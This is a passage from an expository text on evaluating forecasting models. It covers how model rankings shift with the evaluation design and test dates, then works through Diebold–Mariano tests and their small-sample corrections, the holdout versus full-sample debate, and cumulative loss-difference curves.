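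The winner-swap rate is less certain than it appears in the table. Neighbouring stations tend to behave alike, and allowing for this gives a 95 percent interval of 22 to 48 percent for Europe. Monahan and da Silva also ran their method once on 791 other European stations, after settling all its details. The winner changed at 20.3 percent of the background stations in this group and 23.1 percent of those near traffic or industry. One in five may therefore be a better estimate than one in three of the chance of a swap at a new station.

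Both designs scored the same dates at the same horizons, so the choice of test dates cannot explain the displacement. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that differs between freezing a model and updating it each month. One difference is the age of the training data, which in the static split ended about 637 days before the test at the median European station. When the experimenters extended the training data to the start of the test, the displacement fell only from 0.801 to 0.773, so this gap explains little of it.

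That makes the size of the effect puzzling. Closing the 637-day gap barely brought the static ranking closer to the rolling-origin one, and moving the end of training by up to three months hardly changed it. It is hard to see why monthly refits should then matter so much, particularly for SARIMA, which has few parameters, and persistence, which has none. One possible explanation, which the paper's description leaves open, is that the frozen models did not receive new observations as inputs during the test. If so, the displacement reflects old inputs as well as old parameters, and refitting itself may have a smaller effect.

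The rankings changed more between the two designs where the models were close in accuracy. The Diebold–Mariano test, which compares an average loss difference with its noise, found a significant difference between models at 83 of the 425 European stations. The average displacement was 0.624 at those stations and 0.844 at the other 342 (about four in five), where the test found no significant difference.

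Adding six models, including exponential smoothing and the seasonal-naive forecast, raised the winner-swap rate between designs to 60.2 percent in Europe and 67.4 percent in the United States. The swaps occurred among several similar models near the top of the ranking. The displacement fell to 0.540 and 0.550, respectively, because many of the 36 pairs matched a strong model with a weak one and kept their order.

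The small changes also caused more swaps with nine models. In Europe, moving the end of training changed the winner at 27.2 percent of stations, up from 0.8 percent. Moving the refits by fifteen days changed it at 22.8 percent, up from 4.9 percent. When an analyst picks the best of nine models, the choice may therefore depend on the day of the month on which the models were refitted, which papers rarely report.

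### What happened when the scored dates moved

In an earlier version of the fifteen-day shift, the scored dates moved along with the refits. The displacement was 0.721, almost as large as the effect of switching designs, even though the models and the design were the same. It dropped to 0.230 when the scored targets were held fixed. The nine-model run showed the same contrast. The winner changed at 85.9 percent of stations when only 0.5 percent of the scored targets coincided, and at 22.8 percent when all of them did.

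Most of the movement in the ranking in the earlier version therefore came from scoring different days. If Monahan and da Silva had kept that version as their reference, they would have concluded that switching designs moves the ranking hardly more than a trivial change of calendar does.

They treat the 0.721 as the result of a faulty control, which is right if the aim is to isolate the effect of refitting. But it may be the more relevant figure for someone choosing a model for next year, because all of next year's dates will be new. With about 24 forecasts per horizon, a test that started two weeks later could easily have produced a different ranking. Both designs have this weakness, and the remedy is to score more dates.

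The static split and the rolling-origin evaluation in the panel could at least have used forecasts made on every day of the two years instead of once a month. The ranking would then have depended less on which day of the month the analyst chose, even though forecasts from neighbouring days have related errors.

### Elche again

Monahan and da Silva also re-examined the original station, Elche, using a more complete version of its data. With their own two designs, the displacement was 0.286, and the winner was the same at all seven horizons. By this measure, Elche is among the most stable tenth of stations.

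They then repeated the original rolling-origin evaluation. One day ahead, XGBoost had a skill of +0.128, whereas García Crespi and colleagues had found −0.192. Filtering the data to resemble the gaps in the original lowered the skill to −0.148 but did not restore SARIMA's lead over the other models. How the analyst treats missing days thus seems to affect XGBoost's result at short horizons.

The re-run also tried 30 refit calendars, and the timing of the refits accounted for 88.5 percent of the variance in one-day skill among the variations tested. None of the three pairwise differences between the models was significant one day ahead, with p-values of 0.144, 0.283 and 0.288. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally accurate.) SARIMA's one-day skill was 0.099, with an interval from −0.113 to 0.222.

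The reversal in the first study therefore probably reflects a difference too small to establish with one station's data. Ranking changes were common in the larger panel of European stations, but the winner changed from XGBoost to persistence, as it did at Elche, at only 0.9 percent of them.

### Two halves of the M5 test

The M5 competition is a much larger example of how the dates affect a ranking. Entrants forecast 28 days of Walmart sales from a single origin. Adding up the 30,490 product-and-store series at several levels, such as departments, stores and states, brought the total to 42,840 series. The official measure scaled each error and weighted it by dollar sales. It weighted the twelve levels equally, so the one series for total sales counted as much as all the individual products together.

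Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, ranked the 50 best entries separately on the first and last 14 days of the test. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a complete reversal. For comparison, they divided the series at random into two halves, keeping all 28 days of each series, and averaged the correlation over 76 splits.

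| Error measure and series | First 14 days against last 14 | Half of the series against the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Official measure, all levels | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| Official measure, total sales only | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Official measure, individual products only | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mean absolute scaled error, individual products only | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Under the official measure, an entry's rank in the first two weeks did not predict its rank in the last two. Splitting the data by date changed the ranking far more than the other way of halving it, although both use about the same number of errors. Adding more series does not help much if they all cover the same 28 days and a few large totals dominate the score.

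Hewamalage and colleagues acknowledge that their date comparison also compares different horizons. With a single origin, the first fortnight contains horizons 1 to 14 and the second contains horizons 15 to 28, so an entry's rank might change because it is better at short horizons, even if the dates don't matter. They argue that horizon is less likely to be the main cause because the rankings for individual products are stable. That is reasonable, although horizon could still matter more for totals than for individual products.

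The selection of entries also lowers the correlation. The 50 entries had the best scores over all 28 days, so an entry that did poorly in the first two weeks must usually have done well in the last two to be included. But the same selection applied to the split by series, where the correlation was still 0.56, so selection cannot explain the whole difference between the two correlations.

### Comparisons in other fields

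Outside air pollution, Zanotti's retail experiments give the clearest test of refitting, because every schedule used the same test year and forecast origins. The supplementary tables of *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) list each model's error, so a reader can compare weekly refitting with a single fit and count how often the best model changes. LightGBM is another tree-based model, and MLP, NBEATSx, NHITS and TCN are neural networks. The two best models in each case were as follows.

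| Data and loss | Weekly refitting | Single fit |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart, scaled root mean squared error | XGBoost 0.738, LightGBM 0.754 | XGBoost 0.736, LightGBM 0.754 |
| Walmart, quantile loss | XGBoost 0.245, LightGBM 0.247 | LightGBM 0.252, XGBoost 0.254 |
| VN1, scaled root mean squared error | MLP 1.554, NBEATSx 1.704 | NHITS 1.451, MLP 1.455 |
| VN1, quantile loss | MLP 0.806, TCN 0.891 | MLP 0.847, NHITS 0.862 |

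The winner changes in two of the four comparisons. On the Walmart data, changing the schedule leaves the order of all eight models the same under the squared loss, so the displacement is 0. Under the quantile loss, 9 of the 28 pairs change order, which gives a displacement of 0.64. The effect of the schedule on a ranking can therefore depend on the loss, even for the same sales data.

Both new winners lead by less than 1 percent, so choosing the runner-up would barely reduce accuracy. On VN1, MLP had a clear lead with weekly refitting, but NHITS overtook it when fitted only once, as its error fell by 15 percent. In the follow-up study, Zanotti suggests that frequent retraining may add unnecessary variability to global models.

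Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared methods for forecasting the monthly value of work bought through an online marketplace, both in total and for each of 1,887 business customers. The company's own method takes last year's value for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods on the total and 23rd of 25 on individual customers.

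Those two evaluations also differed in their methods, origins and error measures, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and eight origins. The company's method came second on the total and 17th on individual customers. When the researchers ranked the total by the error measure used for customers, the company's method came first. The reversal therefore comes mainly from the choice between total and individual forecasts. Changing the horizon from six to twelve months left the customer-level ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98.

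Both researchers work for the company, and its data are private. But they found the same pattern in the public M5 data, where a similar method ranked first of seven methods on total sales and last on individual products.

Other studies changed the scored data. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark with weekly updates, ranked twelve models by the same procedure in four consecutive weeks, and the order kept changing. *Time to Split* (2025) concerns recommender systems, which predict the next item a user will choose. It compared holding out each user's last action with splitting all users' histories at the same date. The ranking of the best models depended on the split and on which later actions counted as targets.

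*Robust model rankings of forecasting performance* (Bhattacharya and Thomakos, 2018) found that, for exchange rates and inflation, averaging each model's forecasts over sliding fitting windows of different lengths gave more robust rankings. The averages also beat the best single window, chosen with hindsight, more than half the time. Averaging makes the ranking depend less on one arbitrary window length, but all the forecasts are still tested on the same dates.

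### A check to run before naming a winner

An analyst can run a similar check on a single dataset. The procedure below adapts the audit that Monahan and da Silva proposed to the 120-month example from the previous section, with 25 monthly origins from month 84 to month 108 and horizons of 1 to 12 months.

1. Run the evaluation that matches the user's plan, here with monthly refits and an expanding window. Save all 300 forecasts for each model.
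2. List the alternatives to try before looking at the ranking. Otherwise it is tempting to keep adding variants until a favourite wins.
3. Change one choice, refit every candidate that the change affects, and leave everything else alone.
4. Match the forecasts from the two runs by target date and horizon, and drop any without a partner.
5. At each horizon, find the model with the lowest average loss in each run. Count the horizons at which the winner changes, and write down the margins.

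The fourth step catches mistakes that are easy to miss. In the ice-cream example, the single-origin and fit-once tests covered the same four months but had only one scored forecast in common, the one for September made at the end of August.

For the 120-month series, a reasonable set of runs is:

| Run | Compare with | Fits per candidate | Scored targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Monthly refits, expanding window | | 25 | 300 |
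| B. Monthly refits, sliding window of 84 months | A | 25 | same 300 |
| C. Single fit at month 84 | A | 1 | same 300 |
| D. Refits every third month, from month 84 | A | 9 | same 300 |
| E. Refits every third month, from month 83 | D | 9 | same 300 |
| F. Run A's origins 84–95 against its origins 97–108 | each other | 0 | different dates |

The complete set needs 69 fits per candidate, a little under three times as many as run A alone. If the models take a lot of compute to fit, the analyst can leave out run B. Run F needs no extra fits, because it only regroups the saved forecasts. Each of its halves has one origin in every calendar month, so seasonality doesn't make either half easier to forecast.

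Comparing D with E shows how often the winner changes because of a choice that has no practical importance. If the winner changes at one of the twelve horizons between D and E, at five between A and C, and at eight between the two halves of F, the refitting schedule matters but the dates matter more, so neither schedule gives a dependable winner. It is then sensible to score more dates if the series is long enough, and otherwise to report the leading models as close and choose the one that needs less computation.

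Horizons from one series are closely related, so the winners at twelve horizons are not independent results. With many series, it is better to apply the majority rule to each one and report the share with a winner swap. The report should also include the margins. For example, the 0.002 lead in the Walmart quantile comparison counts as a swap but is too small to justify changing models.

When the check uses scaled errors, every model needs the same divisor. Islam and Mohammed first found that their rule for choosing and averaging methods did much worse than the company's standard method. They had divided the rule's squared-error score by a mean absolute error and the other scores by a root mean squared error, which is larger. With the correct divisor, the rule's error was 23.5 percent lower than the standard method's.

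## Measuring the uncertainty of an error difference in a small test set

One model's lead over another can be large enough to matter and still be due to luck, because a different set of test months would have given a different lead. To judge whether luck could explain the lead, an analyst needs a standard error for the difference between the two models' average losses. Separate standard errors for each model are a poor substitute, because a month that is hard to forecast usually raises both models' losses. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's for each month removes much of this shared effect.

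For each scored target, the loss difference is

d(t) = loss of model A − loss of model B,

so a positive value favours B. The formulas below apply to one horizon at a time, with n for the number of differences and d̄ for their mean.

Suppose the ice-cream maker compares A and B on one-month-ahead forecasts for 24 months. Model A's absolute error averages 0.30 thousand litres more than model B's, and the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the differences are independent, the standard error of their mean is 1.2/√24 = 0.245. The t-statistic, which is the mean divided by its standard error, is 1.22, and a 95 percent interval runs from −0.21 to 0.81. Model B is probably better, but the data are compatible with a small advantage for A.

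### The Diebold–Mariano test

Loss differences from neighbouring months are often correlated, and the standard error has to allow for that. Write γ(0) for the variance of the differences and γ(j) for their autocovariance at lag j, the covariance between differences j months apart. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances, and there are n − j pairs at lag j, each of which counts twice. Dividing by n² gives

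Var(d̄) = (1/n) [γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − j/n) γ(j)], with j running from 1 to n − 1.

When n is large compared with the lags that matter, the factors 1 − j/n are close to 1, and the bracket becomes the long-run variance,

ω² = γ(0) + 2 [γ(1) + γ(2) + γ(3) + …].

The standard error of d̄ is then ω/√n. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, built their test on this result. Their statistic is

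DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/n),

where ω̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance. In a long test, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. The test works with any loss, and the two models' errors may be correlated with each other and over time. It does assume that the expected difference stays roughly constant during the test, which a running sum of the differences can help to check.

An analyst can't estimate ω² by adding up every sample autocovariance, because the total contains no information about ω². Diebold and Mariano stopped at lag h − 1 for forecasts h steps ahead. Beyond that lag, the errors of an optimal forecast are uncorrelated because they share no unpredictable events.

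Even so, the estimate tends to be too small. It measures deviations from the sample mean, which is closer to the data than the unknown true mean is. When the differences are in fact independent, the average value of ω̂² is exactly

(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n

times the true variance. For n = 24 and h = 6 this is 14.25/24 = 0.59, so the estimate is 41 percent too low on average. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by the square root of this expression, here 0.77. They also replaced the normal distribution with Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.07 for 24 differences. A DM statistic of 2.40 would shrink to 1.85 and no longer be significant.

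### How often the worse model wins

Suppose the true mean difference is 0.30, so B is the better model. Under the normal approximation, the probability that A comes out ahead in a test is Φ(−0.30/SE), where SE is the standard error of the mean difference and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Autocorrelation raises that chance. In a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), with autocorrelation 0.5, each difference keeps half of the previous one's deviation from the mean and adds new noise. The autocovariances halve with every lag, so

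ω² = γ(0) × (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3γ(0).

The effective sample size is n × γ(0)/ω², so 24 such differences are worth about 8 independent ones. (Keeping the factors 1 − j/n gives 8.5.)

| Differences | SE, independent | Wrong order | SE, autocorrelation 0.5 | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.346 | 19% | 0.600 | 31% |
| 24 | 0.245 | 11% | 0.424 | 24% |
| 48 | 0.173 | 4% | 0.300 | 16% |
| 96 | 0.122 | 0.7% | 0.212 | 8% |

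Choosing the better model most of the time takes far fewer data than proving that it is better. For a 5 percent test to detect the difference 80 percent of the time, the analyst needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.2/0.30)² ≈ 126

independent differences, or ten and a half years of monthly data. With autocorrelation 0.5, the requirement is about 377 months.

With 24 independent differences, the power (the chance of detecting the true difference) is only about 23 percent. Monahan and da Silva's air-pollution panel had about that many scored targets per horizon, so the lack of a significant difference at most of its European stations doesn't show that the models were equally accurate there. Any significant lead for B will also exaggerate its advantage, because the mean of 24 measured differences has to exceed 0.48, or 1.6 times the true value, to be significant.

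### Why overlapping forecasts add so little

Forecasts several steps ahead produce autocorrelated error differences even when both models are good. In the 120-month example, the twelve-month-ahead forecasts made in months 96 and 97 target months 108 and 109. Unexpected changes in months 98 to 108, eleven of the twelve months each forecast spans, can affect both errors.

Suppose the correlation between loss differences falls linearly from 1 at lag 0 to zero at lag 12. Under the variance formula, the 25 twelve-month-ahead differences are then equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. Three forecasts made a year apart would be equivalent to 3, which is slightly more because the 25 overlapping forecasts give too much weight to the middle months. The monthly origins are still useful because they cover the seasons, but 25 is misleading as a sample size.

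If the firm needs one number for the whole year-ahead path, the analyst should first average each model's loss over the twelve horizons at each origin. That gives 25 differences for the test, which are still strongly autocorrelated. Treating all 300 errors as independent observations would make the standard error much too small.

### When the variance estimate fails

ω² is hard to estimate from a short test, and the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold factor only partly corrects for this. With 24 differences, the autocovariance at lag 5 comes from only 19 overlapping pairs. Adding several such noisy numbers at full weight can produce a negative variance estimate, which gives no standard error. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this can happen often with multi-step forecasts. *Comparing predictive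 accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) reports negative estimates in up to 6 percent of cases in simulations with 40 differences and five autocovariances.

The rule of stopping at lag h − 1 assumes optimal forecasts, but a baseline such as persistence is rarely optimal. Coroneo and Iacone compared persistence with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict US economic figures every quarter. They used forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate for 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The plain test included no autocovariances at this horizon and gave a statistic of 2.83, which looks highly significant. But the loss differences had an autocorrelation of 0.67 at lag 1 and 0.30 at lag 2, mostly because of persistence's errors. Including autocovariances in the estimate reduced the statistic to 1.81.

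A common way to include them is with Bartlett weights, which decline steadily and never give a negative estimate:

ω̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 Σ (1 − j/M) γ̂(j), with j running from 1 to M − 1.

The analyst chooses M. A small M leaves out real autocorrelation, while a large one makes the estimate noisier. The usual theory assumes that the noise in ω̂² is negligible, so it keeps the critical value at 1.96 in either case. Fixed-smoothing theory instead treats M as a fixed fraction b of n, so that the noise stays in the calculation and raises the critical value. For a two-sided 5 percent test with Bartlett weights, the value is

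1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting M to the square root of n, rounded down. For 24 differences, this gives M = 4, b = 1/6 and a critical value of 2.46. For 120 differences, the critical value is 2.21.

In the AR(1) example, the autocovariances at lags 0 to 3 are 1.44, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.18. If the sample reproduced them exactly, Bartlett weights with M = 4 would give ω̂² = 2.97 and a standard error of 0.352. The mean of 0.30 would then have a t-statistic of 0.85, and significance would require a mean of 0.87. The variance estimate is still below the true long-run variance of 4.32, so the higher critical value has to compensate for that as well.

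The second fixed-smoothing method estimates ω² by averaging the strengths of the m slowest cycles in the differences, counting only cycles that fit a whole number of times into the test period. Each cycle contributes two degrees of freedom, one from its sine wave and one from its cosine, so the critical value comes from Student's t with 2m degrees of freedom. The recommended m is the cube root of n, rounded down. For 24 differences, that gives m = 2 and a critical value of 2.78.

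A block bootstrap finds the critical value by resampling. The analyst subtracts d̄ from every difference to make the models equally accurate on average, then joins randomly chosen runs of consecutive differences into artificial series of length n. Keeping the runs intact preserves most of the autocorrelation. The analyst computes the t-statistic for thousands of these series and takes as the critical value the number that only 5 percent of the statistics exceed in absolute value.

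Coroneo and Iacone compared these methods on simulated forecasts of equal accuracy, where a correct test would find a significant difference 5 percent of the time. Each rate comes from 10,000 simulations.

| Method | n = 40, h = 2 | n = 40, h = 6 | n = 120, h = 2 | n = 120, h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Diebold–Mariano | 7.5% | 17.3% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| Bartlett weights, normal critical value | 10.9% | 13.3% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
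| Bartlett weights, fixed-smoothing critical value | 5.1% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Slow cycles, fixed-smoothing critical value | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Bartlett weights, block bootstrap | 4.3% | 3.9% | 5.2% | 4.3% |

The three Bartlett rows use the same statistic, so the improvement comes only from the critical value. Replacing the normal shocks in the simulation with skewed ones changed the rates little. With the recommended settings, the tests also lost little power compared with a test that uses the true variance. The bootstrap performed about as well but took more computation, so the fixed-smoothing tests are the easier choice. According to Coroneo and Iacone, the slow-cycle method also did better than the 1997 correction in earlier simulations by Harvey and colleagues.

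These corrections change conclusions in practice. For unemployment from 2007 to 2016, the professional forecasters were significantly more accurate than persistence at the 10 percent level at four of the five horizons under the plain test, but at only one under the slow-cycle test. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, found that fixed-smoothing tests also keep the correct error rate for forecasts of a whole probability distribution.

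All the simulations in the table had at least 40 differences, so they provide less evidence about the 24-month example. Even with a critical value that gives the correct error rate, a short test provides little information and will usually not find a significant difference. The interval around the difference is then more useful than the test result.

### Why one forecast path gives no standard error

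A single-origin test gives one loss difference per horizon. An analyst can still compute a standard error from the differences at twelve horizons, but the result has no clear meaning.

In the ice-cream test, for example, the absolute errors of the persistence forecasts made at the end of August exceeded those of the seasonal-naive forecasts by 0, 5, 11 and 16 over the next four months, with a mean of 8.0. Treating these differences as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 and a t-statistic of 2.3. But they vary mainly because persistence repeats the August figure, which becomes less accurate as winter approaches. That variation does not measure how much the four-month average would change in another year.

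Each complete path counts as one observation, and there is only one path. An unexpected jump in September can affect the errors for all four months, so those errors are not independent. To get a standard error, the analyst needs paths from other origins, from other series, or from simulations of a fitted model. If the paths are simulated, the standard error is only as good as the model.

A fit-once test produces repeated differences at the same horizon, so the Diebold–Mariano test can apply. The resulting standard error describes how the two fitted models' average losses vary over test dates. It doesn't include the variation from fitting the models to another stretch of training data.

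### Forecasts, models and forecasting methods

The Diebold–Mariano test takes the forecasts as given, so it can compare survey forecasts even when participants don't explain how they made them. When the forecasts come from estimated models, the correct test depends on whether the conclusion is about the models or the methods used to fit them.

West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference About Predictive Ability*, considered the models' expected losses at their true parameter values, meaning the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. The estimates in a real test contain errors, which can add to the uncertainty. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, write the resulting variance in a form that simplifies to

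S + λ₁C + λ₂V.

Here S is the long-run variance of the loss differences at the true parameters, V is the contribution of estimation error, and C reflects the covariance between the loss differences and the estimation error. The weights depend on the ratio of test forecasts to training observations and on the refitting scheme. For 36 one-month-ahead forecasts after 84 months of training data, the weights are:

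| Scheme | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Sliding window | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Single fit | 0 | 0.43 |

The extra terms are negligible when the test period is short compared with the training data. They also vanish when the analyst fits the models by least squares and compares their squared errors, provided neither model is a special case of the other. In those cases, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano variance is correct for West's hypothesis too.

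The exception concerns nested models, where the smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. Suppose the analyst has removed the trend and season from sales, leaving independent values with mean μ and variance 1. The small model always forecasts zero, while the large model forecasts the average of the last R months. Their expected squared errors are

small model: 1 + μ²

large model: 1 + 1/R

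If μ is zero, the models are identical at the true parameters, so every loss difference there is zero, and so is the variance used in West's formula. With estimated parameters, the large model does worse by 1/R on average, because it estimates μ instead of fixing it at zero. McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, derived the resulting distribution, which is not normal, and showed that the large model becomes more likely to do worse as irrelevant inputs are added. An analyst who uses the usual critical values will therefore miss useful inputs too often.

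Clark and McCracken describe a bootstrap for this case. The analyst generates artificial series in which the small model is true, using its fitted values and randomly rescaled residuals from the large model. Repeating the complete forecasting exercise on each series gives the critical value. Clark and West (2007), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, offered a simpler correction. They replace the ordinary loss difference with

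(error of small model)² − [(error of large model)² − (small forecast − large forecast)²].

The last term corrects for the noise in the large model's estimates. In the example, the adjusted difference averages 2μ², which is zero only if μ is zero. The analyst tests whether its mean is positive, using an approximate one-sided critical value of 1.645. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, cover cases where the analyst doesn't know whether the models coincide. They add a random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which removes the need for a preliminary test.

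In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) compared forecasting methods, including the noise in their estimates. When one method always forecasts zero and the other forecasts a mean μ estimated from R months, their null hypothesis is μ² = 1/R, where the two methods forecast equally well. With R = 84 and μ = 0.1, μ² is 0.0100 and 1/R is 0.0119, so always forecasting zero is more accurate because the mean is too small to be worth estimating from 84 months. With enough data, the Clark–West test should still reject the small model, which always forecasts zero, because the true mean isn't zero.

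The Giacomini–White framework allows the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic even for nested models. It assumes that the training window stays bounded as the number of forecasts grows, so estimation noise never disappears. This assumption suits a sliding window but does not formally cover an expanding one. Coroneo and Iacone prove their small-sample results within the same framework. Giacomini and White also provide a conditional test of whether information available at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better.

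A firm choosing which forecaster to run should normally use the Giacomini–White comparison. The nested-model tests suit claims such as "temperature helps to predict sales", but a significant Clark–West result does not mean that adding temperature lowers the forecast error.

### Whether holdouts waste data

To assess a claim about a variable such as temperature, some econometricians would fit both models to the complete series, without a holdout, and test whether the extra coefficients are zero. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) objected to the widespread use of the Diebold–Mariano test to compare models. He wrote that the test was intended for comparing forecasts and that simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist for comparing models.

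Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, supplied much of the case against holdouts. Researchers often find that a variable is significant in the full sample but does not improve forecasts in a holdout, and many conclude that the first result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian argued that the holdout test may instead lack power because it uses less data. They simulated large-sample tests of one slowly changing predictor, using 30 to 70 percent of the series for the initial fit. The full-sample tests had more power at every split.

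Inoue and Kilian also rejected the idea that a holdout protects against data mining, where researchers try many predictors and report the best. A researcher who sees a poor holdout result can try another predictor and repeat the holdout test. When they corrected the critical values for a search over two predictors, the one-sided full-sample test still had the most power, but the two-sided full-sample test was no longer consistently more powerful than holdout tests with an expanding window.

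Inoue and Kilian also did not accept structural change as a general argument for holdouts. If a variable has predictive value in only part of the series, the full-sample test will detect it given enough data, while a holdout outside that part may miss it. They acknowledged an exception when the effect reverses exactly halfway through the series and cancels out. The published version, Inoue and Kilian (2005), maintains that neither data mining nor unmodelled change plausibly explains why full-sample tests find predictability more often than holdout tests.

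In *Comment*, a response to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) defended holdouts as a guard against data mining. They simulated series of 50 observations that no predictor could explain, then compared a model with no predictors against every four-predictor model that could be built from a set of candidates. Their threshold was the improvement that a single model would reach 5 percent of the time on the data used to fit it. With 25 candidate predictors, the best model passed that threshold in more than 70 percent of full-sample searches. On new data, the best model passed it in 5 percent of searches only when the search covered 4,845 models.

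The difference comes from estimation error. On average, fitting k useless coefficients lowers the sum of squared errors in the fitting data by k times the noise variance and raises it by the same amount in new data. A large model therefore starts a holdout test at a disadvantage, which chance must offset before the model can win by luck. Diebold had already acknowledged this in a 2013 blog post, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, calling it "potentially a very big deal".

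The large model's disadvantage in holdout tests protects against data mining, but it also makes the tests less able to detect a variable with a small real effect. Hansen and Timmermann accept that this protection weakens if the analyst uses the Clark–West correction, which compensates for the disadvantage. They also agree that the Diebold–Mariano test has little power for deciding whether a coefficient is zero.

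For that purpose, Inoue and Kilian's argument is persuasive, at least when the models are linear and the researcher reports every predictor tried. An ice-cream maker who wants to know whether temperature affects sales should use all 120 months. The argument is much weaker for choosing between SARIMA and XGBoost, because neither is a special case of the other and no standard test of coefficients compares them. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both full-sample and holdout results where possible, since good holdout results are more likely to be spurious when the model fits the full sample poorly.

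## Reading cumulative error differences over time

A full-sample test and a holdout average both reduce a comparison to one number, which cannot show whether a model was ahead all along or only during one unusual year. To see that, an analyst can plot the running sum of the loss differences. For one horizon, put the differences in date order and add them up:

C(t) = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(t).

Since d is model A's loss minus model B's, the cumulative curve rises in months when B is more accurate and falls in months when A is. Its slope in any month is B's advantage that month, and its final value is the mean difference times the number of months, n. In the 24-month ice-cream comparison, B's average advantage was 0.30, so the curve ends at 7.2.

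| Months | Change in the curve | Height at the end | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 7–12 | +4.8 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| 13–18 | −0.6 | 5.4 | −0.10 |
| 19–24 | +1.8 | 7.2 | 0.30 |

If the test had started in month 13, the second half of the curve would have the same shape but sit 6.0 lower. It would end at 1.2, a mean difference of only 0.10. A reader can check any start date by redrawing the zero line at the height of the curve just before that date. This works only if the forecasts stay the same. In a fit-once test, a later start usually means the model is fitted later, which changes the forecasts and requires a new curve.

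Adding the differences gives no more evidence than averaging them. If the differences are independent, the standard error of their sum is the standard deviation times √n, here 1.2 × √24 = 5.9. Dividing the sum, 7.2, by 5.9 gives 1.22, the same t-statistic as for the mean. After 96 months, the standard error would double to 11.8, so even the curve for two equally good models tends to end further from zero in a longer test.

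A single month can also supply much of the sum. If month 9 contributed 3.6, it accounts for half of B's lead, and the other 23 months average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 0.76. Perhaps month 9 had a heatwave that B forecast well. That would count in B's favour, but one heatwave is weak evidence. The analyst should report the result both with and without that month, not just without it.

### Curves for stock-return forecasts

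Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, used such curves to examine whether dividends, interest rates and other variables predict the equity premium, as many researchers had long reported. The equity premium is the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. For each variable, Welch and Goyal compared a regression, re-estimated every year, with a baseline that forecasts the average premium up to that date. Each curve adds up the baseline's squared errors minus the regression's, so it rises when the regression is more accurate.

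For the ratio of dividends to share prices, with data from 1872, the curve fell slightly from 1905 to the Second World War and rose until 1975. It then stayed roughly level until the mid-1990s and fell afterwards. The regression's best period was 1937 to 1984, but more than half of its gain in those years came from the oil crisis and recession of 1973 to 1975.

The summary measure is an out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the regression's mean squared error to the baseline's, with a small adjustment for the number of coefficients. It was −2.06 percent over the whole test and −15.14 percent for 1976 to 2005. Among the annual forecasts, only the share of equity in companies' new financing had a significant out-of-sample result, and that result also depended on the oil crisis. Its R² for the last 30 years was −15.33 percent.

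The choice of dates could also reverse a conclusion. Forecasts based on the ratio of earnings to prices had an R² of −1.78 percent with all the data, but 3.41 percent when Welch and Goyal dropped the years before 1927 and began forecasting in 1947. Moving the zero line would not reproduce this change exactly, because they removed training data as well as test dates.

The curves also help answer Inoue and Kilian's objection that a holdout may miss a real predictor because it uses less data. If noisy coefficients were the problem, the regressions should have done worst early on, when they had the least training data, and improved later. Welch and Goyal instead found good early forecasts and poor late ones. They would trust a predictor only if it was significant in the full sample and its curve drifted upwards, including in recent decades, with the rise not due to one short or unusual period.

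Few later candidates have done better. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov) examined 29 variables from 26 newer papers, along with the original 17, using data up to 2020. Most had lost empirical support, but a handful still performed reasonably well.

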